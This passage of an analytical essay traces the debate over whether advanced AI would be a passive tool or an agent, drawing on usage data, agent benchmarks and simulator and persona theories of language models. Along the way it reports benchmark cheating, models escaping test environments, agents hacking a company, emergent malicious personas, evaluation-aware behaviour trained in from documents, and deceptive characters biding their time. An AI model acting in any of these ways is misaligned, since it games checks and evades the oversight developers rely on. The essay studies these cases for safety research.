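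Davis does not declare a winner. Simplicia claims only that existing methods are not obviously doomed, and she concedes that obedience may break down somewhere between GPT-4 and a superintelligence. Doomimir concedes that she may be right about existing systems.

Some of the clearest statements of the vindication case appeared in the comments. One reader thought Simplicia had conceded too much. The actress story assumes a small agent hidden inside the model, whose goals differ from those of the characters it plays. Models had become far more capable from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but nobody had seen a matching trend towards such an agent. The reader argued that training gave a base model no reason to develop one, because the penalty at each word does not depend on whether the model makes later words easier to predict. The model "still does not want anything", and the reader saw no reason to expect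 greater intelligence to change that.

Another commenter objected that a passive predictor has limits which people do not. Suppose a prompt gives the SHA-256 hash of a password, a code that is hard to reverse, and asks for the password. A person could run a search on a computer or pay the owner five dollars for it. A model that must produce the answer as its very next words can do neither. The first reader replied that nothing in the training of language models resembles such actions. The critic agreed, and concluded that models without them would not reach human level. Developers have since made such actions possible by giving models software to run. The first reader was right about the models of 2023, but the critic better foresaw what developers would do next.

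Another objection was that the shutdown transcript showed only what GPT-4 wrote about being shut down, since nobody had tried to shut it down. A user who wants to switch off a chatbot closes the program without asking its permission. A better test would put the model in a scaffold with a goal, let it work for a while, insert a note that the user is trying to switch it off, and see what it does next. Another commenter suggested giving ChatGPT a command that was labelled as permanently deleting the model but did nothing, then telling it to shut itself down. The objector expected a language-model agent to pass the first test but thought the result would hardly matter, because such agents would be unable to compete even with people. That was a poor forecast, since by 2026 companies were using agents with the same basic design for much of their work.

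The difference between understanding and caring is also easier to see in an agent. The K2-Horizon model apparently understood what it needed to pass a benchmark, but it passed by looking up the solution on GitHub instead of doing the task. Such exploits were rare in that audit, so the cauldron argument describes most of what happened, though the exceptions look more like Soares's broom.

By late 2025 the optimists had to defend their view for models trained with much more reinforcement learning. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, a post from that time, defends it on the grounds that developers keep adding reinforcement learning and the resulting models are still "really nice and somewhat naive", like the world's smartest twelve-year-old. The post includes some doubt and a request for counter-evidence. Its advantage over the 2023 verdicts is that it covers models trained to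 finish tasks. But one would expect niceness in ordinary use both from a model that cares about its users and from a model that has learned which answers earn approval. Chat assistants' tendency to flatter shows how easily winning users' approval can differ from caring about them.

### What people use assistants for

Karnofsky's forecast was partly about demand. He thought people would be content to consult a tool, while Yudkowsky thought the advice would often take more time than it was worth. Usage figures give some idea of who was right.

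OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming used software to classify 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations for a study released in September 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 49% of messages were "asking", 40% were "doing" and 11% were "expressing". OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines asking as seeking information or clarification, doing as wanting ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and expressing as sharing views or feelings without wanting either. Asking was growing, and by June 2025 it had reached 51.6%, against 34.6% for doing, according to Search Engine Journal's *What OpenAI research reveals about future of search*. Deming wrote in the blog post *ChatGPT really does offer mundane utility* that people use ChatGPT as "an advisor, a guide, an oracle, and a mentor".

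At work, by contrast, doing made up 56% of messages in the same study, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University. The difference persisted into 2026, when OpenAI reported in *From asking to doing* that asking was still the largest category outside work, and that people were more than twice as likely to want a task done at work as elsewhere.

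Much of this "doing" still fits Karnofsky's picture. Having ChatGPT draft an email counts as "doing", but ChatGPT stops when the draft is finished and the person decides whether to send it. The share of "asking" therefore understates how much use is passive. Anthropic's first Economic Index, covered in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), found that 57% of use was "augmentation", in which people work with the model, and 43% was "automation", in which the model does the task directly. Automation can also be passive, since Anthropic's later definition includes a request as simple as "translate this document", which an oracle could fulfil.

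People do not necessarily delegate more as they grow used to AI. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that people in countries with high adoption of its Claude models collaborated with them more and automated less. In January 2026, it reported that collaborative use had risen to just over half of conversations on its chat site, though automated use dominated where companies' own programs called the model.

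The consumer figures also leave out a lot, because OpenAI's samples exclude business accounts and Codex, its agent for coding and other work. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical guidance has been the largest topic in the remaining messages every month since March 2025. Between July 2024 and September 2026, work fell from 51.6% of requests to 32.2%, and help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Ordinary people may have found more everyday uses for an adviser, but some programmers may also have moved to agents, which would make ChatGPT look more like an oracle because they now delegate work elsewhere.

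The figures for Codex suggest that this has happened to some extent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of individual users had used it in the 28 days to 11 June 2026, against 17.3% of users in organisations. Yet it produced 16.5% of individuals' output tokens, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). If both figures cover the same people, a very small group of users received about a sixth of the output. For companies, Codex's share of output tokens was 64% in June, as OpenAI reported in *From assistance to execution* (2026). OpenAI cautions that agents write more because they carry out longer tasks, so a count of tokens exaggerates how often people choose them. A count of users understates their use, since one request to an agent can replace an afternoon of questions.

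Anthropic's June 2026 data allow a comparison that depends less on the unit. In chat and in Cowork, its agent for office work, the most common output was an explanation, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Anthropic also compared these conversations with sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, that produced the same kinds of output. For a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. The requests were similar, but Claude Code sessions left more of the decisions to the model, even when the same model, Sonnet, served both. Much of the difference between consulting an AI and delegating to it therefore seems to come from the product people use.

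## The case that the prediction came true and tools became agents

By 2026 companies were selling models that could answer questions in a chat window and also write software, run it and fix it when it failed. Karnofsky had expected sensible people to avoid that combination. People who think the early critics won the argument see the chat assistant of 2022 as a stage on the way to agents, and they say that Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher and essayist, explained in 2016 why that stage would not last.

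### Why the person drops out

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that agents have an economic advantage because people want results, and advice is only a substitute. Someone who opens Google Maps wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving there. An investor wants the profit, not advice about which stock to hold for a few microseconds. A system that delivers the result will therefore take customers from one that only advises, unless it is considerably worse at the job.

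The next step concerns speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much faster a process can become when only part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a share h of the original time, and software makes the rest k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

S cannot exceed 1/h, however large k becomes. Branwen's example is a trading program in which human oversight accounts for half the delay in each decision. Better software can at most double that program's speed, while a rival with no human in the loop has no such limit.

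Suppose an office assistant needs an hour to arrange a trip. Searching, comparing options and filling in forms take 54 minutes, and approving the booking takes six. If software takes over the first 54 minutes, the company has to choose whether to keep the six-minute approval.

| Speed of the software compared with a person | Time per trip with approval | Time per trip without approval | Gain in output from dropping approval |
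|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 60 minutes | 54 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 11.4 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 6.5 minutes | 32 seconds | 12 times |

Human approval takes up a larger share of the total time as software gets faster, from very little with slow software to more than nine-tenths with the fastest. Branwen therefore expected the pressure to remove people from the process to grow as AI improved.

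Companies also care about cost. Suppose the six minutes cost £3 in wages and a wrong booking costs £100 to put right. Dropping the approval then saves money as long as it lets through fewer than three extra mistakes per hundred trips. Better models make fewer mistakes, while the approval still costs £3. If a mistake cost £10,000, though, the approval would be worth keeping if it caught at least three mistakes per ten thousand trips. This suggests that people will go on approving expensive or irreversible actions long after they have stopped approving cheap ones. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about failures that strike many systems at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

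A person can also become a source of errors. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who were not grandmasters were leaving most of the play to the program and winning by choosing well among its suggestions. From around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People's contribution has since shrunk mostly to preparing opening moves. The effect is unusually clear in chess because every game has a result and everyone can see who caused it. A hospital or law firm would find it much harder to tell when its human checkers had started doing more harm than good.

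Branwen's other main example was military drones. The US Air Force was struggling to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its fleet, and Branwen expected the Pentagon to abandon its promise that a person would always make the decision. By 2019 Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards, and in late 2021 Branwen counted this as a prediction come true. The example shows competition weakening an institution's public commitment, although competition between armed forces is harsher than in the market for office software.

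### From a command line to coding agents

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020. By Branwen's account, within a few weeks someone had connected the model to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. GPT-3 was a base model, and the code around it did the job of Tallinn's "master" program. Google soon gave its conversational model LaMDA access to the live internet, and startups such as Adept set out solely to turn language models into agents.

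In spring 2023 hobbyists repeated the experiment with GPT-4. Scripts such as Auto-GPT took a goal in plain English and had the model break it into steps and write its own next prompt. This continued until the model reported success or the user stopped it. The scripts drew a great deal of attention but mostly failed. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion under West's *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), the participant who had called the new systems "extremely non-agentic" noted that outside evaluators had to "coax and prod" GPT-4 into steps that even a rudimentary agent should have taken without being asked.

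OpenAI meanwhile connected ChatGPT to tools itself, adding hundreds of plugins and a large system of virtual machines so that the model could write and run code, browse web pages and connect to services that make phone calls. Developers also began to train models for this kind of work, using the outcome rewards and demonstrations that K2-Horizon's makers describe.

By 2025 agents had become the AI industry's main promise. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares collect some of the announcements in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. xAI presented its Grok 3 model as the start of an age of "reasoning agents", and Microsoft built its developer conference around a similar slogan. Google showed Project Mariner, a prototype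 that operates websites for users and can learn a task from a single demonstration.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, answered talk of a "year of agents" by calling this the *decade* of agents. He compared agents to interns who mostly could not yet do the work because they lacked intelligence and context. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agreed that calling 2025 the "year of agents" was at least premature.

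Tools became agents first in programming. Willison (2026), a programmer, describes coding agents as agents that can both write and execute code, and names Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI as popular examples. Because it can execute code, a coding agent runs the program it writes, reads the error message and tries again, whereas a chat assistant leaves the testing to the user.

One programmer's experience shows how quickly the human step can disappear. *45 Thoughts About Agents*, from Second Thoughts, describes the programmer's return to writing software because Claude Code had become good enough to use without editing or even looking at the code. The programmer's impression is that this was not possible before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A modest improvement in the model was apparently enough to make reading the code seem unnecessary, as one would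 expect from the break-even sum for the Lisbon bookings.

This history largely supports Tallinn's claim that a tool is easily turned into an agent. Connecting a model to the world was easy, and people started on it within weeks, but getting a competent agent took about five more years and a good deal of training aimed at that purpose. Tallinn had pictured an oracle so capable that a trivial loop around it would be enough. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were not that capable, so the loop alone gave poor results and developers had to change the model as well.

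An agent's scaffold is easier to inspect than the habits its model acquired in training. Anyone with access to the scaffold can read its code and see each request it sends to the model, but the habits are stored in the model's weights, where nobody can read them directly. Karnofsky's early doubts about the "master" program were therefore partly right about the engineering, though wrong about the temptation to build agents.

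### What agents could do by late 2026

Branwen argued that people will prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse. Agents were considerably worse from 2020 to about 2024, so the popularity of chat assistants in those years is not evidence against the argument. The measurements from 2025 and 2026 show how fast agents have been closing that gap.

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing whether AI can deliver a result instead of advice. It gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the finished work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent managed 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The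 best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but even the best agent still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It calls this the model's time horizon. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026) that publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase it tenfold in a year.

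A longer horizon also reduces the human share of the work. Suppose each handover between person and machine takes six minutes. A 27-hour job divided into one-hour pieces then needs 27 handovers, or 2.7 hours of a person's time. If the agent can take the whole job at once, it needs only one six-minute handover, plus the time people spend checking the result, since the agent fails at half of such jobs.

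In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October, agents working inside the company completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these percentages describe only the work they thought worth delegating.

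According to the same report, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Together with Codex's 64% share of the text that companies received from OpenAI's models in June, this is fairly strong evidence that organisations choose agents when they have the option. The number of agents an organisation has is much weaker evidence. Willison quotes Boris Mann's remark that "11 AI agents" means about as much as "I have 11 spreadsheets".

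### How the participants look back

Branwen has kept defending the 2016 argument in online discussions. In one, a reader who had followed the debate since Karnofsky's essay said they had almost accepted that tools become agents until language models arrived with "a very surprising lack of agency", which no alignment theorist had predicted. Branwen replied that the models had an enormous amount of agency, because they learn by imitating text written by people, who are agents. Branwen said that the models write plans unprompted and can direct a robot without being trained to, and that developers had kept giving them more ways to act because it made them more useful, "exactly as predicted".

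The reader was not persuaded. They answered that a language model will use whatever software people connect to it, but it shows no wish to change the world and stops after each reply. Someone else pointed out that the original argument was only that agency is an advantage, not that AI could not first improve in other ways.

Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "agency". Branwen meant the ability to pursue an aim once someone supplies the aim and the means, and the results of 2025 and 2026 strongly support that view. The reader meant wanting something. A score on freelance projects does not show whether a model wants anything, so the benchmarks do not resolve the reader's doubt. But the reader also complained that the critics' theory made poor predictions, and its prediction of what developers would build next was a good one.

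Branwen judged Dario Amodei more harshly in a 2023 comment. Branwen summarised Amodei's position in the 2013 conversation with MIRI as saying that neural networks would tend not to have goals, or would be easy to align and confine to answering questions, and that they would work through database lookups and transparent logic. That view "has not aged well", Branwen wrote, and it made Anthropic, the company Amodei went on to lead, "ironic indeed". Another reader asked whether a machine that answers questions was not exactly what people had. Branwen said no, because language models had turned out much more like people than Amodei had suggested, and nothing inside them resembled a database lookup followed by logic. The reader explained that by "oracle" they had meant only a system that answers and does not act.

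Branwen is right about the mechanism, although it was Steinhardt who described the database in 2013 and reported that Amodei found such a system plausible. The reader has the better case on outward behaviour, since the assistants of 2023 did mostly answer questions. Amodei had argued only that people could plausibly build an oracle, which is compatible with companies, including his own, later building agents.

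Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that companies are deliberately making AI into agents because users want agents and investors are excited about them. The evidence for this is overwhelming. They also argue that developers could not keep AIs as docile tools even if they wished to, because training AIs to be more effective tends to make them "more driven". Their examples include an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming problems. Developers had already set these models to work as agents, so the episodes are not evidence that passive systems become agents without developers intending it.

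Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director at the time of the 2013 conversation, returned to the early predictions in summer 2026, after OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked another company. He asked Anthropic's Claude models how well four early documents had held up. The models judged Yudkowsky's 2006 paper on AI risk and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mostly right about the nature of the problem and mostly wrong about the nature of the technology. Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* described drives that some AIs have since shown, although those AIs are not built as Omohundro expected. The fourth document was the transcript of the 2013 conversation, in which the models judged Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient participant.

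The exercise carries limited weight because Muehlhauser had not vetted the assessments and the judge was a product of a company that another of the five participants runs. Still, its mixed result fits the rest of the evidence. The early critics foresaw what people would want to do with a capable general system, but not that such a system would begin by imitating human writing.

### What the demand for agents proves

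The main objection to this case is that it shows people built agents because they wanted them, but little else. It doesn't show that passive systems were unworkable or that the agents are dangerous.

The objection is right that tools can work, but Branwen's argument never depended on their failing. Branwen called their use a "highly unstable equilibrium", meaning that people who keep to tools lose out to people who don't. In the Lisbon example with the fastest software, a firm that approves every trip handles about nine an hour per approver. A competitor without approvals arranges about 110 an hour with each copy of the software, and can run as many copies as it likes. The first firm could go out of business even if its tool worked perfectly.

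Tool AI works as a safety plan only if the tools work and everyone able to build an agent either refrains or is stopped. Karnofsky saw part of this in 2012, when he proposed security measures against the reckless few who would build agents anyway. He did not foresee that the leading companies would build them, with their customers' enthusiastic support. A participant in the discussion that West opened argued that even if a laboratory left its model unconnected, people on the internet would quickly connect it. This is true of any model that outsiders can call from their own programs, but a developer that offered only a chat window could make connecting the model considerably harder.

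The premise that users want results rather than advice also has exceptions. Someone who asks what a diagnosis means or how a mortgage works wants an explanation, and once they have it, an agent has nothing left to do. Seeking information was still the largest category of ChatGPT use outside work in 2026, so passive use has persisted alongside agents. Branwen's argument applies best where the user wants a finished product, such as working software or a booked flight, and most of the money may well be in that kind of work.

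The market argument does not establish what agents will aim at, so it does not show how dangerous they will be. A program that trades shares without asking anyone is an agent in Branwen's sense. When the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012, its software was malfunctioning, not pursuing a plan of its own. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper on what agency means in people and machines, describes the capacities that agents have and passive systems lack as a source of both great promise and great risk. Whether the promise or the risk predominates depends on facts about the agents that sales figures do not provide.

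In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky said that if developers only ever trained AI to predict the next word, there would be basically no reason to expect it to seek power. Soares had disputed this with him, arguing that such a system would either never reach human-level intelligence or would have to acquire power-seeking motives on the way. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, and he told listeners to take that financial stake into account.

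Reinforcement learning made Karnofsky more worried, but less than he had once expected. Years earlier he had assumed that companies would give an AI an open-ended instruction such as "make me money", let it work for a long time, and reward it according to how much it made. Such training could teach an AI that deceiving people and gathering resources earns reward. Instead, developers have relied on short tasks with results they can check, and have got further that way than he would have guessed. He compared the resulting AI to a career software engineer, who may have learned to cut corners and play office politics but has probably not learned to want to take over the world.

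In Karnofsky's 2012 essay, safety came from an AI that did not act at all. In 2025 he hoped people could get useful work out of agents that do act, as long as their training had not rewarded the pursuit of power. He said he was not confident that this would hold up, because he expected the training tasks to get longer.

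## The case that the old categories do not fit language models

Karnofsky and his critics argued over whether an advanced AI would be a tool or an agent, and people still cite language models as evidence for one side or the other. Some people who worked most closely with the early models think neither word fits. In their view, a model trained to predict text can produce the behaviour of an agent, an oracle or a tool, depending on the text it is continuing, but the model itself is none of these.

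The best-known statement of this view is Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a researcher who writes as janus. It came out almost three months before ChatGPT, so it is mostly about base models, particularly GPT-3.

### What janus rejected

Most theory about dangerous AI dealt with agents, so janus tried that label first. A chess program trained to win is itself the player, and it tries to win every game. But GPT is distinct from the characters it plays. In one of the essay's examples, a prompt casts the model as a desperate smuggler who must carry a bucket of radioactive material across several borders, and the model works out whom to bribe and how to get a visa. It would continue a story about the customs officer just as readily, and when the smuggler's scene ends, the network does nothing to keep him in existence. The philosopher David Chalmers had compared GPT-3 to "a chameleon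 that can take the shape of many different agents".

Branwen had suggested that people who use GPT long enough come to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. janus thought this assumed an agent behind the roles that nobody had observed. An agent that cared about predicting text should try to get text that is easier to predict, look for ways to improve itself and avoid shutdown, and nothing in GPT's training rewards any of that.

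The oracle label fails for a different reason. Designers optimise an oracle to give true answers, whereas GPT's training rewards realistic text. Given "How long is the flight to Lisbon?", a base model predicts what people write after such a question, which may be a confident wrong guess or another question. It answers correctly when a correct answer is the likeliest continuation, for instance after a list of questions with the right answers filled in. A wrong answer therefore shows only how the model responds to that prompt. As janus conceded, GPT looked like an oracle from the outside because it produced text only when prompted and usually kept no memory between calls, but those features came from how people chose to run it.

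The objection to "tool" is weaker. For janus, a tool is a system optimised for one task, as Google Maps is for finding routes, and GPT's developers had not optimised it for any particular task. Karnofsky, however, had defined a tool as a system that has no goal of its own and with which a person does the acting. A base model behind a text box meets both conditions, even though it doesn't score and rank options as Karnofsky imagined.

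Instead, janus proposed the word "simulator" and explained it by analogy with physics. The laws of physics govern everything that happens to a student in an exam, but nobody says that physics failed the exam. In the same way, the network is a rule for getting from one stretch of text to the next, and the characters in the text develop according to that rule. The question "Is GPT an agent?" then splits in two, because the rule is not an agent but some of the characters are. Those characters can have any goal, and any level of skill up to the limit of what the network can predict.

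Scott Alexander brought the idea to a wider audience on the blog Astral Codex Ten, where he gently joked about the pioneers who had spent the 2010s arguing over which of the old designs was safest.

### Why prediction rewards no effect on the world

The claim that the rule has no goals rests on how pre-training works. For a document made of the words w₁ to wₙ, the model's total penalty is

−[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)].

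Every w in the formula comes from an already written document. Training penalizes a bad guess, and the model then has to predict the next word of the real document anyway. Its predictions cannot change the rest of the document or lead to an easier one. Training therefore cannot strengthen a habit of choosing words for their effect on a reader, because no reader ever responds.

The same penalty does reward an accurate picture of people who choose words for their effect. To predict what a swindler in a novel will say next to the rich widow he is flattering, the model has to represent what he wants and what he thinks she will believe, so a better predictor writes a more convincing swindler. But training rewards the model only for predicting the text, not for the swindler's success. If swindlers get caught in that kind of novel, the model will write his arrest.

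The calculation for one word can store information that is useful for later words, so the model isn't entirely short-sighted. During training its predictions never influenced anything, so training gave it no reason either to take its own influence into account or to ignore it. Once people read its output and its predictions do have consequences, its behaviour depends on how it generalises, which nobody can infer from the formula.

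### One prompt, and who might have written the answer

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask how people could get valuable work from a pure predictor. They compare the model to a program that forecasts what a camera will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the process that turns events in the world into text on the internet and then into training data. A prompt amounts to telling the model that the camera has recorded certain words. The model infers what kind of world would have produced them and continues from there. The user can therefore specify the recorded text but not the facts about the world that produced it.

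They prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model replied that unfortunately there was no single solution, and went on to discuss what one might involve. That is a sensible prediction, since a document with that title probably wouldn't contain a solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the heading, after the Alignment Research Center, a respected group in the field, the model wrote the opening of a report that claimed to present a full solution. The second heading produced a better attempt, though possibly only a better imitation of a report that makes a large claim. The model had also been partly trained as an assistant, so this was not a clean test of a base model.

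The danger grows as the request gets more ambitious. Another GPT-3.5 model wrote a bland article headed "The future of AI", and when the researchers prompted it to name the author, its answer was "an AI writer". Hubinger and colleagues compare this to guessing who played a superb game of chess. The most likely player was a grandmaster in 1990 but a computer by 2022. A request for superhuman research may likewise lead a model to predict text written by a superhuman AI, and some such AIs would want to deceive the reader.

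A little arithmetic shows how this happens. Let h be the chance, by the model's estimate, that people publish a document like the one in the prompt, and m the chance that a hostile AI already exists and would plant one. The hostile AI's share of the prediction is then

m / (m + h).

Suppose a manipulative AI has a one in 1,000 chance of producing the text a prompt calls for. If the prompt calls for a complete solution to alignment within a year, which people have a one in 10,000 chance of producing, the AI's share of the total probability is about 91%. If it calls for a modest result that people have a one in ten chance of producing, the share is about 1%. The model need not be superintelligent to mislead people, because even a fair guess at what a manipulative AI would write could do so.

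Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to keep m / (m + h) small, and find problems with each:

- A user can describe a world in which AI progress has stopped, for example because a nuclear war has set civilisation back but left some safety researchers at work. A hostile AI that already existed could fake the news of the war, though, so this cannot push the risk below m.
- Developers can train only on text from before powerful AI. The model then knows less, and there are fewer useful things to ask it.
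- They can remove all AI-written text from the data. But any AI text that got through would show the model that such text can appear, and a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.
- Users can split a large job into many modest requests. If each carries an independent 1% risk, a hundred requests will include one bad answer on average.

Their most practical advice is to ask for no more than the model can do, since a more ambitious request adds risk without adding ability. They think careful prompting might safely get whatever some conceivable group of people could produce, but nothing beyond that. The early writers hoped for much more from an oracle, which they expected to be useful because it would outthink humanity.

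A predictor can also go wrong by affecting what it predicts. Suppose investors ask a model for the price of a share a year from now and trade on the answer. If it forecasts a fall, they sell and the price falls. When several forecasts would each come true once published, accuracy doesn't determine which one the model gives. A model that favoured the forecast most certain to come true would push the world towards predictable outcomes. These could include people's deaths, since, as Hubinger and colleagues remark, "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". They discuss having people commit to ignoring the answer whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and asking the model what would happen in that case. They doubt that this is enough, because other AIs might still predict the forecast and act on it.

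Nobody has observed these larger dangers. They follow from assuming a near-perfect predictor, and GPT-3.5 was far from that. It tended to classify articles dated in the future as fake, but it classified one article as fake when dated 2050 and as authentic again when dated 2100.

### A foundation without goals

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* proposes a design based on the difference between the network and the character. It won an honorable mention in a contest on corrigibility, the property of letting people correct an AI or switch it off. The proposal distinguishes goal-seeking in a model's output from goal-seeking in the model. If the model's probabilities are accurate everywhere, the model cannot have a hidden aim, because any aim would make some words likelier than they should be. Such a predictor has no preference about its off switch, so it has no reason to press the switch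 or guard it. The ordinary program around the model switches it off by no longer calling it. The broom in Soares's story failed on this point, but the comparison is imperfect because the broom had a cauldron to fill and the predictor by itself has no task.

The *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism", the name for this property, acknowledges that a perfect predictor can still write covertly dangerous instructions, and that anyone who follows them comes to the same harm as if a hostile agent had written them. It recommends such a system only as "a more forgiving foundation" for building other agents. A prompt is enough to produce an agent, and in the comments the *FAQ*'s author agrees that the character people build on that foundation "is almost certainly not going to be well-described as goal agnostic itself".

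The author gives two reasons why the distinction matters. First, disaster takes more mistakes with a predictor. A system that searches without limits for the highest score goes wrong unless its designers aim it perfectly, whereas somebody has to prompt a predictor badly and then act on what it writes. Second, a predictor gains nothing by disguising its calculations, even when it predicts a liar, so researchers who examine its internal workings have a better chance of spotting the lie. Both reasons are reasonable, but they are about accidents. The author thought misuse accounted for 75–80% of a roughly 30% chance of catastrophe, and goal agnosticism does nothing to prevent misuse.

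One reader added that a system with no goals also has no goal of being careful, a danger that agents might not share. It could hand over a powerful technology without checking the side effects, because nobody had asked it to.

This reassurance also depends on how long the model plays one character. Another reader thought that a character's preferences would matter little unless the prompt kept the model playing that character for a whole task. Agent products do this, because the scaffold keeps the same instructions and the growing record of the work in front of the model for hours. Still, Raymond D (2024) argues in *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* that an agent that works by predicting and copying another agent's actions can perform well without resisting certain kinds of shutdown. Two copies with different prompts also need not share a purpose, whereas two copies of an AI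 with its own goal would. But an agent that imitates someone who would resist shutdown may resist it too.

The proposal includes a test for hidden aims. Researchers cut real documents in half, have the model write new second halves, and score both versions on many possible goals. If the model's versions consistently score higher on some goal, the model may be leaning towards it. The author had not run the test in time for the contest. No list of goals could be complete, and an already hostile model might hide its leaning.

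After its training as an assistant, GPT-4 became worse at judging how likely its own answers to exam questions were to be right. This shows that the training had damaged the accuracy on which the argument depends, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 had acquired goals. The author would rather keep training models to predict text, with the examples labelled for qualities such as niceness and correctness so that users can ask for each separately. One invented sample, with high niceness and very low correctness, is a cheerful explanation that dolphins never built a civilisation because they can't swim.

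### The assistant as a character

Hubinger and colleagues had warned against asking a predictor for an AI's side of a conversation, because nobody could be sure that the predicted AI was safe. Developers built the first chat assistants in just this way, by giving a base model a few sample conversations with a helpful assistant and having it write the next reply.

In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) asks what sort of character that assistant is. Its creators gave it manners but very little inner life, so a model playing it must fill in the rest from other sources, including what people have written about AIs. Readers drew practical advice from the essay, such as not teaching the assistant to think of itself as a next-word predictor, since the assistant is a character played by the network that does the predicting.

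Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this into a theory that researchers can test. The three work at Anthropic. They propose that a base model learns to portray a great many characters and that later training picks out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example then works as evidence about who the Assistant is. To predict what an example will teach, one asks what sort of person would give that reply. They collect several results that fit:

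| Training text | What the model did afterwards | Who would behave like that |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in reply to ordinary requests | Expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world | Someone malicious |
| The same code, but with users asking for insecure code | Showed no broad change | Someone following instructions |
| Old-fashioned names for birds | Put the number of US states at 38 | Someone in the nineteenth century |
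| Statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German | Answered in German when told that it was Pangolin | Pangolin, as described |

The first two rows are the most persuasive, because the code is the same in both and only what it implies about the writer changes. Studying the first effect, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strengthened the bad behaviour when they turned it up and weakened it when they turned it down. The same pattern was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The training had apparently brought out a type of character that the model could already write.

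In the Pangolin result, the model learned a harmless habit from descriptions, without any examples of Pangolin speaking German. Hua and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also learn from descriptions to behave differently under test, which matters more for safety. They trained Nvidia's Llama Nemotron model on documents which said that it adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations. The model then did so when it was told, or could work out, that it was being evaluated.

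Stories about dangerous AIs might make real ones dangerous. In one experiment, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a half-sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips", the standard goal of the runaway AI in thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training rewarded any such aim, so the paperclips almost certainly came from text it was trained on. The test is weak evidence about what Claude wants, though, because the researchers had already implied that it had a secret goal and the model only had to name one.

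Experiments that change the training data provide better evidence. Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues (2026) made the finished assistant behave worse by adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training data, and better by adding descriptions of well-behaved ones. The reported effect is in the direction nostalgebraist worried about. Hubinger agreed with nearly everything in the essay but doubted that talk about future alignment problems has a *substantial* effect. Whether it does depends on how much behavior changes at the amounts of such text found in ordinary data.

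A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay gave a reason why even a modest effect from stories about treacherous AIs could matter. Later training removes bad behaviour that shows up during training, but many different characters would behave well there, including a deceptive one biding its time. On this account, the stories influence which of these characters the model ends up with, and the developers' checks during training would give the same results for all of them.

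### What reinforcement learning does to the distinction

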